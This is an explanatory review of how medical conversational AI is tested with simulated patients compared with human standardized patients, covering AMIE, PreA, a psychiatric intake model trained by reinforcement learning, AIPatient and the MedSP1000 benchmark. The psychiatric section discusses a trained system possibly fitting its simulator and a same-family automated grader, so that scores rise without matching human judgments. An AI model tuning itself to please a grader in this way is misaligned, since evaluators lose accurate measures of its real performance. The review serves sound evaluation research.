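Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators can show which agent is better even if they don't predict exact success rates. They recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. Testers can also use the human results to correct the simulated scores statistically.

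None of the three studies properly tests this reply. Both customer-service studies tested only one agent with people, so they had no human ranking to compare with the simulated one. The medical study had three models, but the differences between their users were fairly small. The best evidence for the reply is the UCLA and Arena study of fidelity measures, in which one simulator put most pairs of agents in the same order as real users did. But the ranking can still be wrong if the simulator's errors favour one agent. For example, an agent that asks clear, patient questions might do much better than its rivals with confused people, but gain nothing with a simulated customer who is never confused.

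The participants in these studies weren't real users either, since they read a description of somebody else's problem and had little at stake. A customer who really wanted a larger water bottle would be unlikely to forget which size to ask for, but a participant might misread the instructions. Some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blame on the user may therefore be much rarer in real life, and the human success rates may be too low.

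Scripts can also make the task easier. Participants in the medical study had all the symptoms in front of them, in plain language and with the timing worked out. A real patient has to notice the symptoms, remember them and decide which are worth mentioning. But a real patient can answer questions that no script covers, and has a much stronger reason to take the AI's answer seriously, so it is hard to predict whether real patients would do better or worse than the participants.

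### AI interviews with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE system with 100 adults who had booked an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston. Up to five days before the appointment, AMIE questioned each patient by text and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it. Eight weeks after the visit, a panel of doctors used the patient's records to decide the final diagnosis.

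No conversation met the criteria for stopping. Of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, 88 (90%) had their final diagnosis among AMIE's first seven suggestions, and 55 (56%) had it as the first. Other doctors compared AMIE's list of diagnoses with the clinic doctors' list, without knowing which was which, and found no significant difference in quality.

This shows that an AI system can obtain useful histories from people with real symptoms, which no simulator could establish. But the 90% figure has weaknesses. For 52 patients, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis. Most of the clinic doctors who answered the survey had read AMIE's conversation before the appointment, so its suggestions could have influenced the diagnosis that later counted as correct. The panel didn't see AMIE's output, but it relied on records written by doctors who had.

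The patients were also an easier group than the general public. Clinic staff had excluded anyone who needed emergency care, so the study couldn't show whether AMIE recognises an emergency. The study also excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, and participants needed a laptop or desktop computer. They knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful.

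Even so, they differed from patients in simulations. They rated the conversations lower than actors playing patients had in earlier AMIE studies, and fewer than half thought the system was honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Someone who doesn't trust the system may leave out an embarrassing fact. In two other conversations, which the researchers excluded, the patient wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in the clinic's records. A simulated patient built from those records would have opened with the wrong problem.

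In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a much larger, randomized trial with 2,069 patients or people accompanying them at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds of the participants had about nine exchanges each with a chatbot called PreA, which then gave the specialist a report. When patients used PreA without help from staff, consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes without PreA. These patients also rated ease of communication with the doctor higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44 without PreA.

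The trial is good evidence that PreA changed the consultation, but not that its questions improved the diagnosis. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI-assisted intake, points out that the reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, so the benefits may not have come from the history alone. PreA's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's notes in 66.7% of cases, and most of the rest had no notes to compare. But the doctors had read PreA's report first, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Patients also spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, more than the consultation time it saved.

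PreA's developers had used simulated patients to choose which of two versions to test. One followed a design they had worked out with patients and medical staff, and the other was the same model with extra training on recordings of local consultations. On 300 simulated patients, experts gave the diagnoses in the first version's reports an average of 4.67 out of 5, compared with 2.47 for the second. In the trial with real patients, the first version's diagnoses scored 4.49, but this isn't strictly comparable with the 4.67 because it leaves out cases where PreA and the doctor disagreed.

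A defender of simulators would want testers to use them this way, to choose between two systems when the difference is large, before trying the better one on people. The results with simulated patients didn't mislead the developers about how good the chosen version's reports would be. But Tao and colleagues never tried the rejected version with real patients, so the trial couldn't confirm that the simulated tests had identified the better version.

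## How human standardized patients are trained and checked

Medical schools faced the problem of fair comparison long before anyone tested a chatbot. Their solution was the standardized patient, which simulated patients imitate.

### From an artist's model to undercover visits

Howard Barrows, a neurologist, introduced the first standardized patient at the University of Southern California in 1963. UMass Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* traces the idea partly to a patient in a neurology examination. The patient told Barrows that he had punished a hostile examinee by moving an abnormal reflex from one side of his body to the other. Barrows thought he could teach a healthy person to fake such findings.

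Barrows trained Rose McWilliams, an artist's model, to play "Patty Dugger", a woman with multiple sclerosis whose legs were paralysed and who was blind in one eye. The character was based on a real patient at a Los Angeles hospital. He also wrote a checklist on which McWilliams recorded what each student did. Medical schools across the country complained about the use of actors.

Examiners later built whole exams from such encounters. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between timed stations, many of them with a standardized patient, and examiners score everyone on the same scales. *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014) describes a ten-station OSCE in Alberta that helped decide which of 142 foreign-trained doctors could enter specialist training. One actor per station couldn't see that many candidates, so the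 organisers ran four parallel circuits and trained four people for each case.

Candidates in an OSCE know that someone is marking them, so researchers who want to see how doctors normally practice send standardized patients into clinics undercover. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes such studies in India, China, Kenya and South Africa. The researchers know the correct diagnosis because they wrote the case, and since every doctor sees the same case, a clinic can't look bad just because its patients are sicker. Doctors in these studies typically made the correct diagnosis less than half the time.

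### The procedure step by step

In *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, Zhao, Gillani and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail an undercover study they ran in four cities in Pakistan.

The researchers began with four cases, from a patient with an unexplained cough to one whose tuberculosis had probably become resistant to drugs. They used treatment guidelines to decide in advance what a doctor should do in each case. A panel of physicians, economists, anthropologists and tuberculosis specialists approved the cases.

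Each script had a fixed opening line. The patient in the simplest case says, "Doctor, I have a persistent cough and fever that is not improving." A doctor who asks the right questions learns that the cough has lasted two to three weeks and produces phlegm, and that the patient has night sweats and has lost weight. These details should make the doctor suspect tuberculosis.

Zhao and colleagues recruited healthy members of the public and avoided professional actors. They trained 32 people, kept 23, and assigned those 23 to cases based on how they did in dry runs. Each person played only one case. The training included how to avoid injections, invasive tests and swallowing medicines.

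Other teams have trained people much faster:

| Study | People | Training | Undercover visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, tuberculosis | 32 trained, 23 used | Two months, including dry runs | 3,321 |
| Rural China, asthma | 5 | About two weeks | 104 |
| New York, four routine cases | At least 4 per case | 7 hours and a practice visit | 60 |
| New Jersey, diabetes and back pain | Not reported | 8 hours | 217 |

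The Chinese figures come from *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which adapted a script from an earlier study in India. The New York study is *Unannounced standardized patients* (Zabar, Hanley and colleagues, 2014), and the New Jersey study is *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020). Both American teams hired actors, which may explain some of the difference in training time. None of the four studies compared shorter training with longer, so they don't show how much training is enough.

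After the visit, someone completes a checklist of the doctor's questions, examinations, diagnosis and prescriptions. In Pakistan, a second, accompanying standardized patient did this within half an hour. In rural China, the researchers interviewed the patient and checked the answers against a hidden recording. *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care between Public and Private Providers*, a study in urban China, trained twelve postgraduates only for this task.

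The choice of what to score matters as much as the accuracy of the checklist. Kwan and colleagues warn that doctors' rankings can change greatly depending on whether researchers count recommended questions, correct treatment or unnecessary drugs. For example, a doctor may ask every recommended question and still prescribe the wrong medicine.

Portrayals can also drift as people tire or get into habits. In earlier research that Baig and colleagues cite, accuracy was lowest at the start of the day, improved by the fourth to sixth encounter and fell again after the seventh to tenth. Baig's team filmed the first, middle and last encounters of each session and found no change over time. Consistency may also depend on the role. The review *Reliability in Healthcare Simulation Setting* describes a study in which the emotional strain of playing relatives of a child with delayed speech made people's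 performances less consistent.

### How accurately people play their parts

Medical educators used standardized patients for more than twenty years before anyone measured whether their performances were standardized. In *The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence* (Tamblyn, 1989), raters watched 451 filmed encounters from two universities, in which 49 standardized patients played 15 cases. The raters compared each performance with a list of the case's essential features, counting only the features that the student had given the patient a chance to show.

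Average accuracy was 90.2%. Seven of the 49 patients made no errors, and another seven scored below 75%. Even two patients trained together by the same trainer could differ widely, averaging 95% and 74% in a case of nerve damage from diabetes. The raters gave patients the benefit of the doubt when an answer was unclear, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

Tamblyn separated features that a standardized patient got wrong every time from those they got wrong only sometimes. Of 116 errors, 38 were constant, and she attributes these mainly to faulty training. A constant error gives every student who meets that patient the same false evidence, and more encounters with that patient won't average it out.

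In this study and a second one, students tended to score higher with less accurate patients, so the patients' errors seem to have biased scores upward as well as adding noise.

Errors in disclosure are the most worrying kind for a test of questioning. In the Alberta exam, six people at two sites played a woman with an ectopic pregnancy, a dangerous condition in which the embryo grows outside the womb. One of them volunteered the gynaecological history in all six of her filmed encounters, so the candidates she met didn't have to ask for information that was central to the diagnosis. Another volunteered it in only one of six.

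This problem is not visible in the published accuracy totals because they appear to count volunteered information as correct portrayal. Such information supplied 12 of the first woman's 38 marks and helped give her the highest total of the six. Oversharing should lose marks when a fidelity checklist is totaled.

### Checking the scores

A person who plays the patient well may still grade students poorly. When Tamblyn had different standardized patients rate the same student performances, their scores correlated at only 0.41, and some were consistently more generous than others.

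*Performance of standardized examinees* describes a check on the whole scoring process, in which researchers trained people to play strong or weak examinees and sent them through the exam. After corrections from video, the strong examinees averaged 77.3% and the weak ones 44.0%, with the strong ones scoring higher in every case. The videos revealed 47 mismatches between an examinee's training and the score they received, mostly in communication skills. Because the researchers knew roughly what each score should be, they could find faults that comparing two markers might miss.

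Even perfect scoring of one case says little about a doctor, who may be good with chest pain and poor with headaches. The usual formula for the reliability of a longer exam is:

reliability with n cases = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between the same doctors' scores on two different cases, and reliability is the expected correlation between their scores on two sets of n cases each. If r is 0.2, an invented but plausible value, ten cases give a reliability of 0.71 and sixteen give 0.80, a common target for important exams. If r is 0.1, reaching 0.80 takes 36 cases.

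Real exams are roughly this long, and few schools could afford one with 36 cases. The students in Tamblyn's first study saw 16 cases over three days, and the trainee doctors in *Assessment of clinical skills of residents utilizing standardized patients* (1991) saw 19 over two half-days.

### Whether doctors notice

An undercover visit measures ordinary practice only if the doctor believes the patient is real. Before their main study, Zhao and colleagues warned 44 doctors that a fake patient would come within two months, and afterwards asked them whom they had suspected. The doctors detected 3.6% of visits overall, but 10.5% of those in which the fake patient presented a case of suspected drug resistance.

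Detection was higher in the American studies. In New York, 22% of the trainee doctors reported noticing a standardized patient, though mostly after the visit and often because colleagues had talked. In New Jersey, researchers emailed doctors to say they had seen a standardized patient and to ask whether they had realised. Doctors replied about 92 of 217 visits and said they had suspected it in 19, which is 21% of the visits with a reply and 9% of all visits.

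In both American studies, doctors who noticed that they were seeing a standardized patient did about as well as those who didn't, although 19 suspected visits are too few to rule out a modest effect on performance.

### Written cases and medical records

Undercover visits are laborious, so researchers have looked for cheaper substitutes. One is the vignette, a written case that asks doctors what they would do. Another is chart review, in which someone scores the notes from a visit. Peabody and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, used all three methods on 20 physicians and eight cases at two American clinics for veterans. UCSF (2004) reports a larger study at four sites. The scores are the percentage of recommended steps that doctors took:

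| Study | Standardized patients | Vignettes | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 76.2% | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| 2004 | 73% | 68% | 63% |

Vignettes came closer than records both times. But similar averages don't show that a vignette can identify which doctors are good, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues reviewed 15 such reports, including the 2000 study, in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (2009). They considered comparing averages inappropriate for this purpose, and only four of the 15 reports used suitable statistics.

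The asthma study in rural China shows that the match can be uneven. Village doctors prescribed antibiotics at nearly the same rate for the vignette (65%) and the undercover patient (63%). But 55% prescribed five or more drugs for the vignette, and none did for the patient. Some of that gap arose because the undercover patients had to refuse injections, which the vignette allowed.

Medical records can leave out things the doctor did, which would explain the records' low scores in the table. They can also include things the doctor didn't do. Before researchers gave doctors in New Jersey feedback, 18% of the tasks they checked were in the notes but not on the recording.

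### Limits of the method

Kwan and colleagues found that building a trained team was the most expensive part of using standardized patients, and that each visit was then fairly cheap. The New York actors earned $25 an hour, so wages would be $175 per person for seven hours of training and about $16 for an average visit of 39 minutes. Trainers, travel and scheduling add to the cost.

Healthy people can portray only some conditions. They can't fake an injury or an advanced pregnancy, and the Pakistani standardized patients' lungs sounded normal when a doctor listened to them. Researchers have also validated the method only for single visits, which excludes much of the care of long-term illness.

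Sick children are also difficult to simulate. In Myanmar, Aung, Montagu and colleagues used a life-size doll and an actor playing the mother, and told the doctors it was a role-play (*Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*, 2012). They compared how 20 doctors behaved with the doll and with a real feverish child. Most average scores were similar, but for questions about earlier malaria medicines, doctors averaged 1.55 points out of 5 with the child and 0.3 with the doll. People may question a patient less thoroughly when they know the patient is pretend.

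Standardized patients also tell a clearer story than many real patients do, because their trainers don't want them to mislead the doctor. Their backgrounds may differ too. In Pakistan, 20 of the 23 standardized patients had studied at university, which is unlikely to be true of most people with tuberculosis there.

Standardized patients have no illness to worry about, and they don't take the medicine they are prescribed, so nobody learns whether the treatment would have worked. Their cases also have a correct answer, which many of the real patients' cases in the AMIE study lacked.

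### What carries over to language models

Much of the preparation used for human standardized patients also works for simulated ones. A tester can have clinicians approve the case, the opening line and the correct outcome before writing any instructions for the model. Dry runs are also useful if the tester is willing to reject a simulator that fails, as Zhao and colleagues rejected nine of their 32 trainees. Auditing each case separately helps too, because a person or model that plays one patient well may play another badly.

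Standardized examinees may be the most useful practice to borrow, and they are much cheaper with software. For the chest pain case, a tester could write one scripted questioner that asks about exertion, sweating and smoking, and another that only says "Tell me more". A fixed model would then make a diagnosis from each transcript. If the two scripts lead to similar scores, the simulator probably reveals too much without being asked, or the opening message already contains the answer.

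Some precautions needed with human actors are unnecessary when a model plays the patient. A complete log replaces the hidden recorder and the actor's memory. A model doesn't tire over a hundred cases, although it can lose track of details within a long conversation, and its provider may change it between tests. In a text conversation, it can also play a pregnant woman, an accident victim or a worried parent, and running 36 cases is easy.

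Several actors trained to play the same patient will have different habits, so comparing them can reveal one who volunteers too much. This check has no simple equivalent for patients simulated by language models, because the models are more likely to share a fault and comparing them may not reveal it.

Researchers call standardized patients the gold standard because they have compared trained people's performances with scripts and recordings, and checked whether doctors suspected they weren't real patients. This evidence of accuracy doesn't carry over to a language model given the same script, because the model has passed none of those checks.

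## Simulated patients compared with human-played patients

A tester can check directly whether a simulated patient is a good substitute for a person by giving both the same cases and having the same AI systems interview them. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities did this in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (October 2026). They also changed the grader and the patient one at a time to show how much each affected the scores.

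### A psychiatric interviewer trained in simulation

The researchers trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with reinforcement learning. The model interviewed simulated patients, a second model scored each interview, and the training made higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers then compared the trained system with the original model (the base model), giving both the same instructions.

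The patients in these cases reveal some facts only when the interviewer asks the right question, and others only when the interviewer earns their trust. In one case, an employer has sent a 27-year-old software developer for assessment because of his erratic behaviour at work. If the system asks about sleep, he says he is sleeping one or two hours a night. The cause of his symptoms is a high dose of a steroid, which he began taking for asthma two weeks earlier. He explains this timing only if the system acknowledges his frustration and gives a medical reason for asking. A system that doesn't learn the timing could easily misdiagnose him with bipolar disorder.

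For the human comparison, 32 psychiatrists played the patients in 60 cases by text chat. The same psychiatrist played each case twice, once with each system, at least 48 hours apart and without knowing which system was which. The researchers chose psychiatrists over actors because the person playing the patient had to judge, message by message, whether the system had done enough for the patient to reveal a guarded fact. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts, one per transcript, also without knowing which system had been used.

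The trained system got the higher overall grade in 46 of the 60 cases. The graders rated its list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the base model. Practice on simulated patients therefore also improved the system's performance with people.

### Changing the grader, then the patient

The researchers next asked whether a fully simulated test would have measured the same improvement. They first had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the psychiatrists' conversations. They then kept this grader, replaced the psychiatrists with the simulated patient from training, and ran each case four times with each system.

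To compare results on different scales, they divided the average gain from training by how much the gain varied between cases (its standard deviation):

| Patient | Grader | Standardised gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrist | Automated grader | 1.48 |
| Simulated patient | Automated grader | 2.11 |

Changing only the grader doubled the standardised gain. The automated grader's scores correlated moderately with the psychiatrists' grades, at 0.58 for the trained system's transcripts and 0.57 for the base model's. But it scored the trained system higher in 55 cases and the base model higher in only five, all near-ties. The psychiatrists had preferred the trained system in all five of those cases, and had not preferred it in 14 others.

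These high scores may come partly from the training, because a model from the same family as the grader supplied the scores that the system learned from. When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna regrade a larger set of simulated interviews, the trained system still scored higher, but its lead fell from 0.270 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Changing the patient then had these effects, with the automated grader scoring both sets of conversations from 0 to 1:

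| Measure | Psychiatrist as patient | Simulated patient |
|---|---|---|
| Trained system's median number of turns | 60 | 16 |
| Base model's median number of turns | 8 | 8 |
| Average gain from training | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Both systems scored higher with simulated patients than with human-played ones, the base model by 0.10 and the trained system by 0.23. The simulated test therefore made the benefit of training look about 60% larger.

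The trained system was ahead in every clinical category, whoever played the patient and whoever graded. Simulated patients exaggerated its lead in some categories but not others. For communication, the standardised gain was 0.90 with psychiatrists and 1.83 with simulated patients, while for treatment and other management decisions it was 1.10 with both. High communication scores also seem to have been easy to get with simulated patients. More than half of the trained system's conversations with them scored at least 4 out of 5, and these scores barely correlated with its communication scores with psychiatrists in the same cases (0.09).

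### Predicting which cases training would help with

A developer may also want to know which cases a new system handles better than the old one. The researchers therefore checked whether cases that scored high in simulation also scored high with psychiatrists. The correlation was 0.68 for the base model and 0.43 for the trained system, but only 0.14 for the difference in scores between the two.

A correlation of 0.14 looks like a complete failure, but some of it is due to noise. A score that changes every time the test runs can't correlate strongly with anything. The highest correlation to expect between two noisy scores is:

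highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second score)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between cases that would reappear in a rerun. The study reports it for each system's simulated scores. Reliability for the difference between the systems can be estimated from how well each simulated run matched the others (0.41). The psychiatrists played each case only once with each system, so the calculation below assumes that their conversations were as repeatable as single simulated ones.

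| Score | Reliability, average of four runs | Reliability, one run | Highest expected correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Trained system | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Difference between them | about 0.63 | about 0.30 | about 0.43 | 0.14 |

Under this assumption, even a perfect simulator would have reached only about 0.43 for the difference. The actual figure is still low, but its 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.40, so the simulator may have been only slightly worse than perfect or useless for this purpose. The difference is noisier than either score because subtracting removes what the scores share, such as how hard the case is, but keeps the random variation from both. A tester who wants to know where one system beats another therefore needs repeated conversations with people as well as with simulators.

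The result was better for the category closest to questioning, which covers the history of the illness, past psychiatric problems, substance use and social background. In this category, the differences correlated at 0.43 between the two kinds of patient when the automated grader scored both. But the differences found with simulated patients correlated at only 0.06 with the psychiatrists' own grades, so a tester couldn't have relied on the fully automated result even here.

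### Why the gain was larger in simulation

Practice on this simulator may explain part of the trained system's higher score. The system may have learned what this simulator treats as a sign of trust, and a person may want something different. But the base model had never trained on the simulator and still scored 0.10 higher with it, so practice can explain at most the additional rise of 0.13 in the trained system's score.

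The psychiatrists may also have guarded the hidden facts more strictly. As in the earlier example with systems A and B, refusing to answer direct questions would lower both scores and narrow the gap between them. Counting how many of these facts each kind of patient revealed, and after how many questions, would help distinguish this explanation from familiarity.

The two kinds of patient may also have had different information. According to the methods section, the simulator received the whole case profile, including the diagnosis, which the psychiatrists' instructions left out, but an appendix suggests that both worked from the same role sheet. If the simulator did receive the diagnosis, its answers could have hinted at it, although an experienced psychiatrist could probably work out the diagnosis from the role sheet anyway.

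Interviews with psychiatrists also had no turn limit, and the longest took 165 turns. Simulated interviews stopped at 60 turns, and during training the system lost points once an interview reached 30. The 60-turn limit can't explain the trained system's median of 16 turns in simulated interviews, because three quarters of them took 21 turns or fewer. The penalty probably taught the system to finish early, but it didn't do so with the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists used a different chat interface, and the researchers did not separate its effect from the patient's. The trained system's simulated interviews were much shorter, so longer conversations can't explain their higher scores.

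A tester could narrow the cause by running both systems with a second simulator that neither has trained on, in the interface the people used. If the gain fell towards 0.21, familiarity with the first simulator would be a likely cause.

The psychiatrists' conversations aren't a perfect standard either. The researchers warn that psychiatrists may present symptoms in an overly structured, textbook way. Psychiatrists know which facts matter and can recognise a good clinical question, while a frightened patient might answer the same question vaguely or take offence. They also hadn't gone through the rehearsals and checks that make a standardized patient consistent. Using the same psychiatrist for both systems keeps personal habits from favouring one of them, but the trained system's much longer interviews could have revealed which system the psychiatrist was talking to. The difference between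 0.21 and 0.34 therefore shows how far results from simulated patients and psychiatrists playing patients disagree, and results from real patients might differ from both.

The researchers conclude that simulated tests can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. Their evidence that the tests rank models correctly covers only two systems, one of which was clearly better, so it doesn't show that the simulator would correctly rank two systems of similar ability.

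### Actors in Google's AMIE studies

Google has based its main claims about AMIE, a diagnostic system that later interviewed real patients in Boston, on tests with human-played patients. In an early study, patient actors in a remote OSCE typed to either AMIE or a primary care doctor. In this and other text-based tests, AI systems matched or outperformed the doctors on diagnosis, treatment advice and perceived empathy. But typing may have put the doctors at a disadvantage, since they are more used to consulting by phone or video.

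*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed much of that disadvantage. Fifteen professional actors played 100 cases, and each case was played with AMIE by video, with AMIE by text and with one of ten primary care doctors by video. The doctors kept their cameras off because AMIE had no face to show. Twenty other doctors graded the consultations using a list of points specific to each case.

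| Measure | AMIE by video | Doctors by video |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all points earned | 83% | 68% |
| Share of history-taking points earned | 86% | 78% |
| First diagnosis correct | 91% | 77% |
| Average length | 8.9 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

Graders rated AMIE's questions as better, and it took about the same time. AMIE scored higher with video than with text (83% compared with 75%), mostly because it could watch the patient and guide a physical examination. Its diagnoses were about equally accurate with either. A text-only test may therefore be enough for many cases that a doctor can diagnose from the history, although the cases tested weren't designed to be hard to diagnose over text.

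The developers used simulated patients to improve AMIE before the study with actors. The simulated patient spoke aloud, and written captions described what a camera would show, such as the patient pressing on the lower right of the abdomen and wincing. On 20 cases, the full system earned 87% of the points, compared with 71% for a version without the parts that plan the consultation and watch the patient. This was useful evidence that the more complex design was better.

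The captions also made the test easier, because a system given the word "wincing" doesn't have to detect it. When the developers used video and audio clips instead, AMIE scored only 24% on tremors and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes, weaknesses that the simulated conversations couldn't have revealed. The full system scored 87% in simulation and 83% with actors, but the cases and graders were different, so the similar scores don't show that the simulation predicts results with actors. Nagda and colleagues recommend automated tests for comparing versions of a system but say these tests can't replace randomized studies with professional actors.

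Actors limited the test in other ways. The developers had to leave out conditions that an actor can't perform, including skin diseases, and had trouble recruiting older actors. AMIE's synthetic voice also revealed to the actors that they were talking to an AI. Nagda and colleagues cite research in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to a chatbot rather than a doctor. An actor might react the same way, but a simulated patient may not unless instructed to.

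### What students' ratings can show

Medical schools want simulated patients for teaching, so some comparisons with human-played patients rely on students' opinions of the simulators. *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents offer potential* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes AIPatient, a simulator built from 1,500 hospital records. When a student asks how long the chest soreness has lasted, one component looks up the answer, another checks that it fits the question, and a third puts it into the patient's own words. AIPatient answered 94% of test questions correctly, compared with 69% for a version without the look-up and checking steps.

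Twenty medical students then compared AIPatient with trained volunteers who had no medical background. There were ten volunteers according to the results section and eight according to the methods. Each student interviewed two patients twice, once played by AIPatient and once by a volunteer, through a text chat that hid which was which. The students rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5:

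| Statement | AIPatient | Human volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| The patient showed believable emotions. | 4.37 | 3.74 |
| I had no technical difficulties, such as delays. | 4.39 | 3.79 |
| The session improved my clinical reasoning. | 4.41 | 3.97 |
| I reached a preliminary diagnosis. | 4.27 | 3.87 |
| The patient followed the case script without contradictions. | 4.32 | 4.08 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. They suggest that students would accept AIPatient as a practice partner. However, a volunteer who types each answer is bound to be slower, and that alone could lower some of the ratings.

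These ratings are much weaker evidence of whether AIPatient would be suitable for testing. The paper counts the statement about reaching a diagnosis as a measure of diagnostic accuracy, but a student can agree with it and have the wrong diagnosis. A student who hasn't read the script can notice when the patient contradicts itself, but not when it changes a fact and sticks to the change. Each student also met every case twice, so they already knew the story by the second conversation.

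A simulated patient that overshares can get higher ratings because it is easy to interview. The students obtained at least as many key facts from AIPatient as from the volunteers in most parts of the medical history. That is good for teaching, but AIPatient may have given some of those facts without being asked, especially as some students found its answers too wordy.

A few changes to this design could give a tester more useful evidence. Each student would see a case only once, and the researchers would record whether the diagnosis was right and which facts the student asked for. If the students who did best with human patients also did best with AIPatient, AIPatient would be more credible as an assessment tool. Twenty students with two cases each would be far too few, because a single doctor's performance varies so much from case to case.

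### Comparing the replies themselves

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and human-played patients' replies to the same questions. The researchers took 21 transcripts in which a person played a patient with a breathing problem. They gave ten language models the facts of each case and the doctor's original questions in order, then compared the models' replies with the person's at 1,095 points in the conversations.

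The people's replies averaged 12.9 words. GPT-4o (11.8 words) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (13.2) came close, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 and Mixtral-8x7B 89.7. The people also used more fillers and other interjections, about 1.1 per reply, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for the models. Replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closest in meaning to the people's, but no model was closest on every measure.

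The length of the replies matters most for a test of questioning, since a patient who uses three times as many words has more chances to reveal facts that nobody asked for. The researchers didn't count facts, so the extra words may have been harmless. Their measure of meaning is also too coarse for this purpose, because it would probably rate "it lasts a few minutes" and "it lasts a few hours" as very similar, although a doctor would draw different conclusions.

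Every model's replies were also closer in meaning to the question than the people's replies. On one scale, where 1 means identical in meaning, the people's replies scored 0.60 and the models' scored between 0.67 and 0.73. People may answer only part of a question or drift to another worry. If so, a system tested only with simulated patients would have fewer chances to show that it can notice an incomplete answer and ask again.

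The models expressed more negative emotion than the people. An automated classifier labelled 69.3% of the people's replies as neutral. The models' share was about 18 percentage points lower, and their replies showed more fear, disgust and sadness. This may help to explain why students found AIPatient's emotions more believable than the volunteers', since strong emotion is easy to notice in a text chat even if it is exaggerated. But the people in both studies were playing patients, and someone who is ill might well show more fear than a healthy person reading from a script.

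The method can't show how disclosure builds up over a conversation, because the doctor's questions came from the old transcript. A model that gave away the whole history in its first answer would still have been asked every later question. The models were also instructed to make up a relevant answer when the transcript lacked a fact, so some of their replies were invented by design. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues recommend the comparison as a quick first screen before human evaluation, which seems reasonable because it would rule out a simulated patient that speaks in 90-word paragraphs.

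### Teaching cases turned into simulations

Medical schools have written thousands of cases for human standardized patients. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,638 of them into a benchmark called MedSP1000 in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases*. The cases come from MedEdPORTAL, a collection of peer-reviewed teaching materials, and have 24,602 scoring criteria in total, or about 15 each.

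An automated process splits each case into four parts:

- The tested system gets the opening situation and the patient's main complaint.
- The simulated patient gets the patient's script.
- A separate model, the environment controller, gets the examination findings and test results, and decides when the patient's condition changes.
- The automated grader gets the scoring criteria.

In one case, a man taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, develops slurred speech and weakness in his right arm. The simulated patient can describe these symptoms, but only the controller can provide the brain scan and blood results. The controller doesn't invent results that the case can't support.

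Twelve clinicians compared 100 of the converted cases with the original documents and rated the conversions 4.78 out of 5 on average. They also rated 100 completed simulations on qualities such as faithfulness to the case and accuracy of the grading, and 97.7% of these ratings were 4 or 5. These are good results for such a large automatic conversion. But the clinicians compared the simulations with written cases, and did not check whether a person playing the patient would have given the tested system the same information.

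The best system tested, GPT-5.5, met 60.4% of the criteria, and the best specialised medical model met 40.0%. The 60.4% is not a reliable estimate of the mark GPT-5.5 would get in a medical school exam. The teaching cases were designed for a trained person playing the patient, who knows how to hold back a fact or react to a clumsy question, and the psychiatric study found that replacing that person can change a score considerably. The criteria also cover much more than questioning, including treatment and teamwork, so a tester interested in questioning would need to score the relevant criteria separately.

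MedSP1000 would make it unusually easy to compare simulated patients directly with human-played ones. Its cases have scripts and scoring criteria written for human standardized patients, and some medical schools already use these cases with trained actors. Those actors could play a sample of the cases in text chats with the same AI systems, and the same graders could score both sets of conversations.

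## Correcting simulated results with a small human study

When people play the patient in a sample of the cases, the tester can use their conversations to check and correct the simulated score. The corrected score can be more precise than a score based on the human conversations alone, although the improvement may be tiny when the tester is comparing two systems.

### The combined estimate

Suppose a tester has 1,000 cases. A simulator plays the patient in all of them, and people play the patient in 60 that the tester picks at random. The tested system and the scoring stay the same. The corrected score is:

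corrected score = human mean on the n cases + w × (simulated mean on all N cases − simulated mean on the same n cases)

Here n is 60, N is 1,000 and w is a weight, usually between 0 and 1. In an invented example, the system correctly diagnoses 50% of the 60 cases with people, 75% of the same cases with the simulator, and 71% of all 1,000 cases with the simulator. The 60 cases were apparently slightly easier than average, so the human score is probably slightly too high. With a weight of 0.5, the corrected score is 50 + 0.5 × (71 − 75) = 48%.

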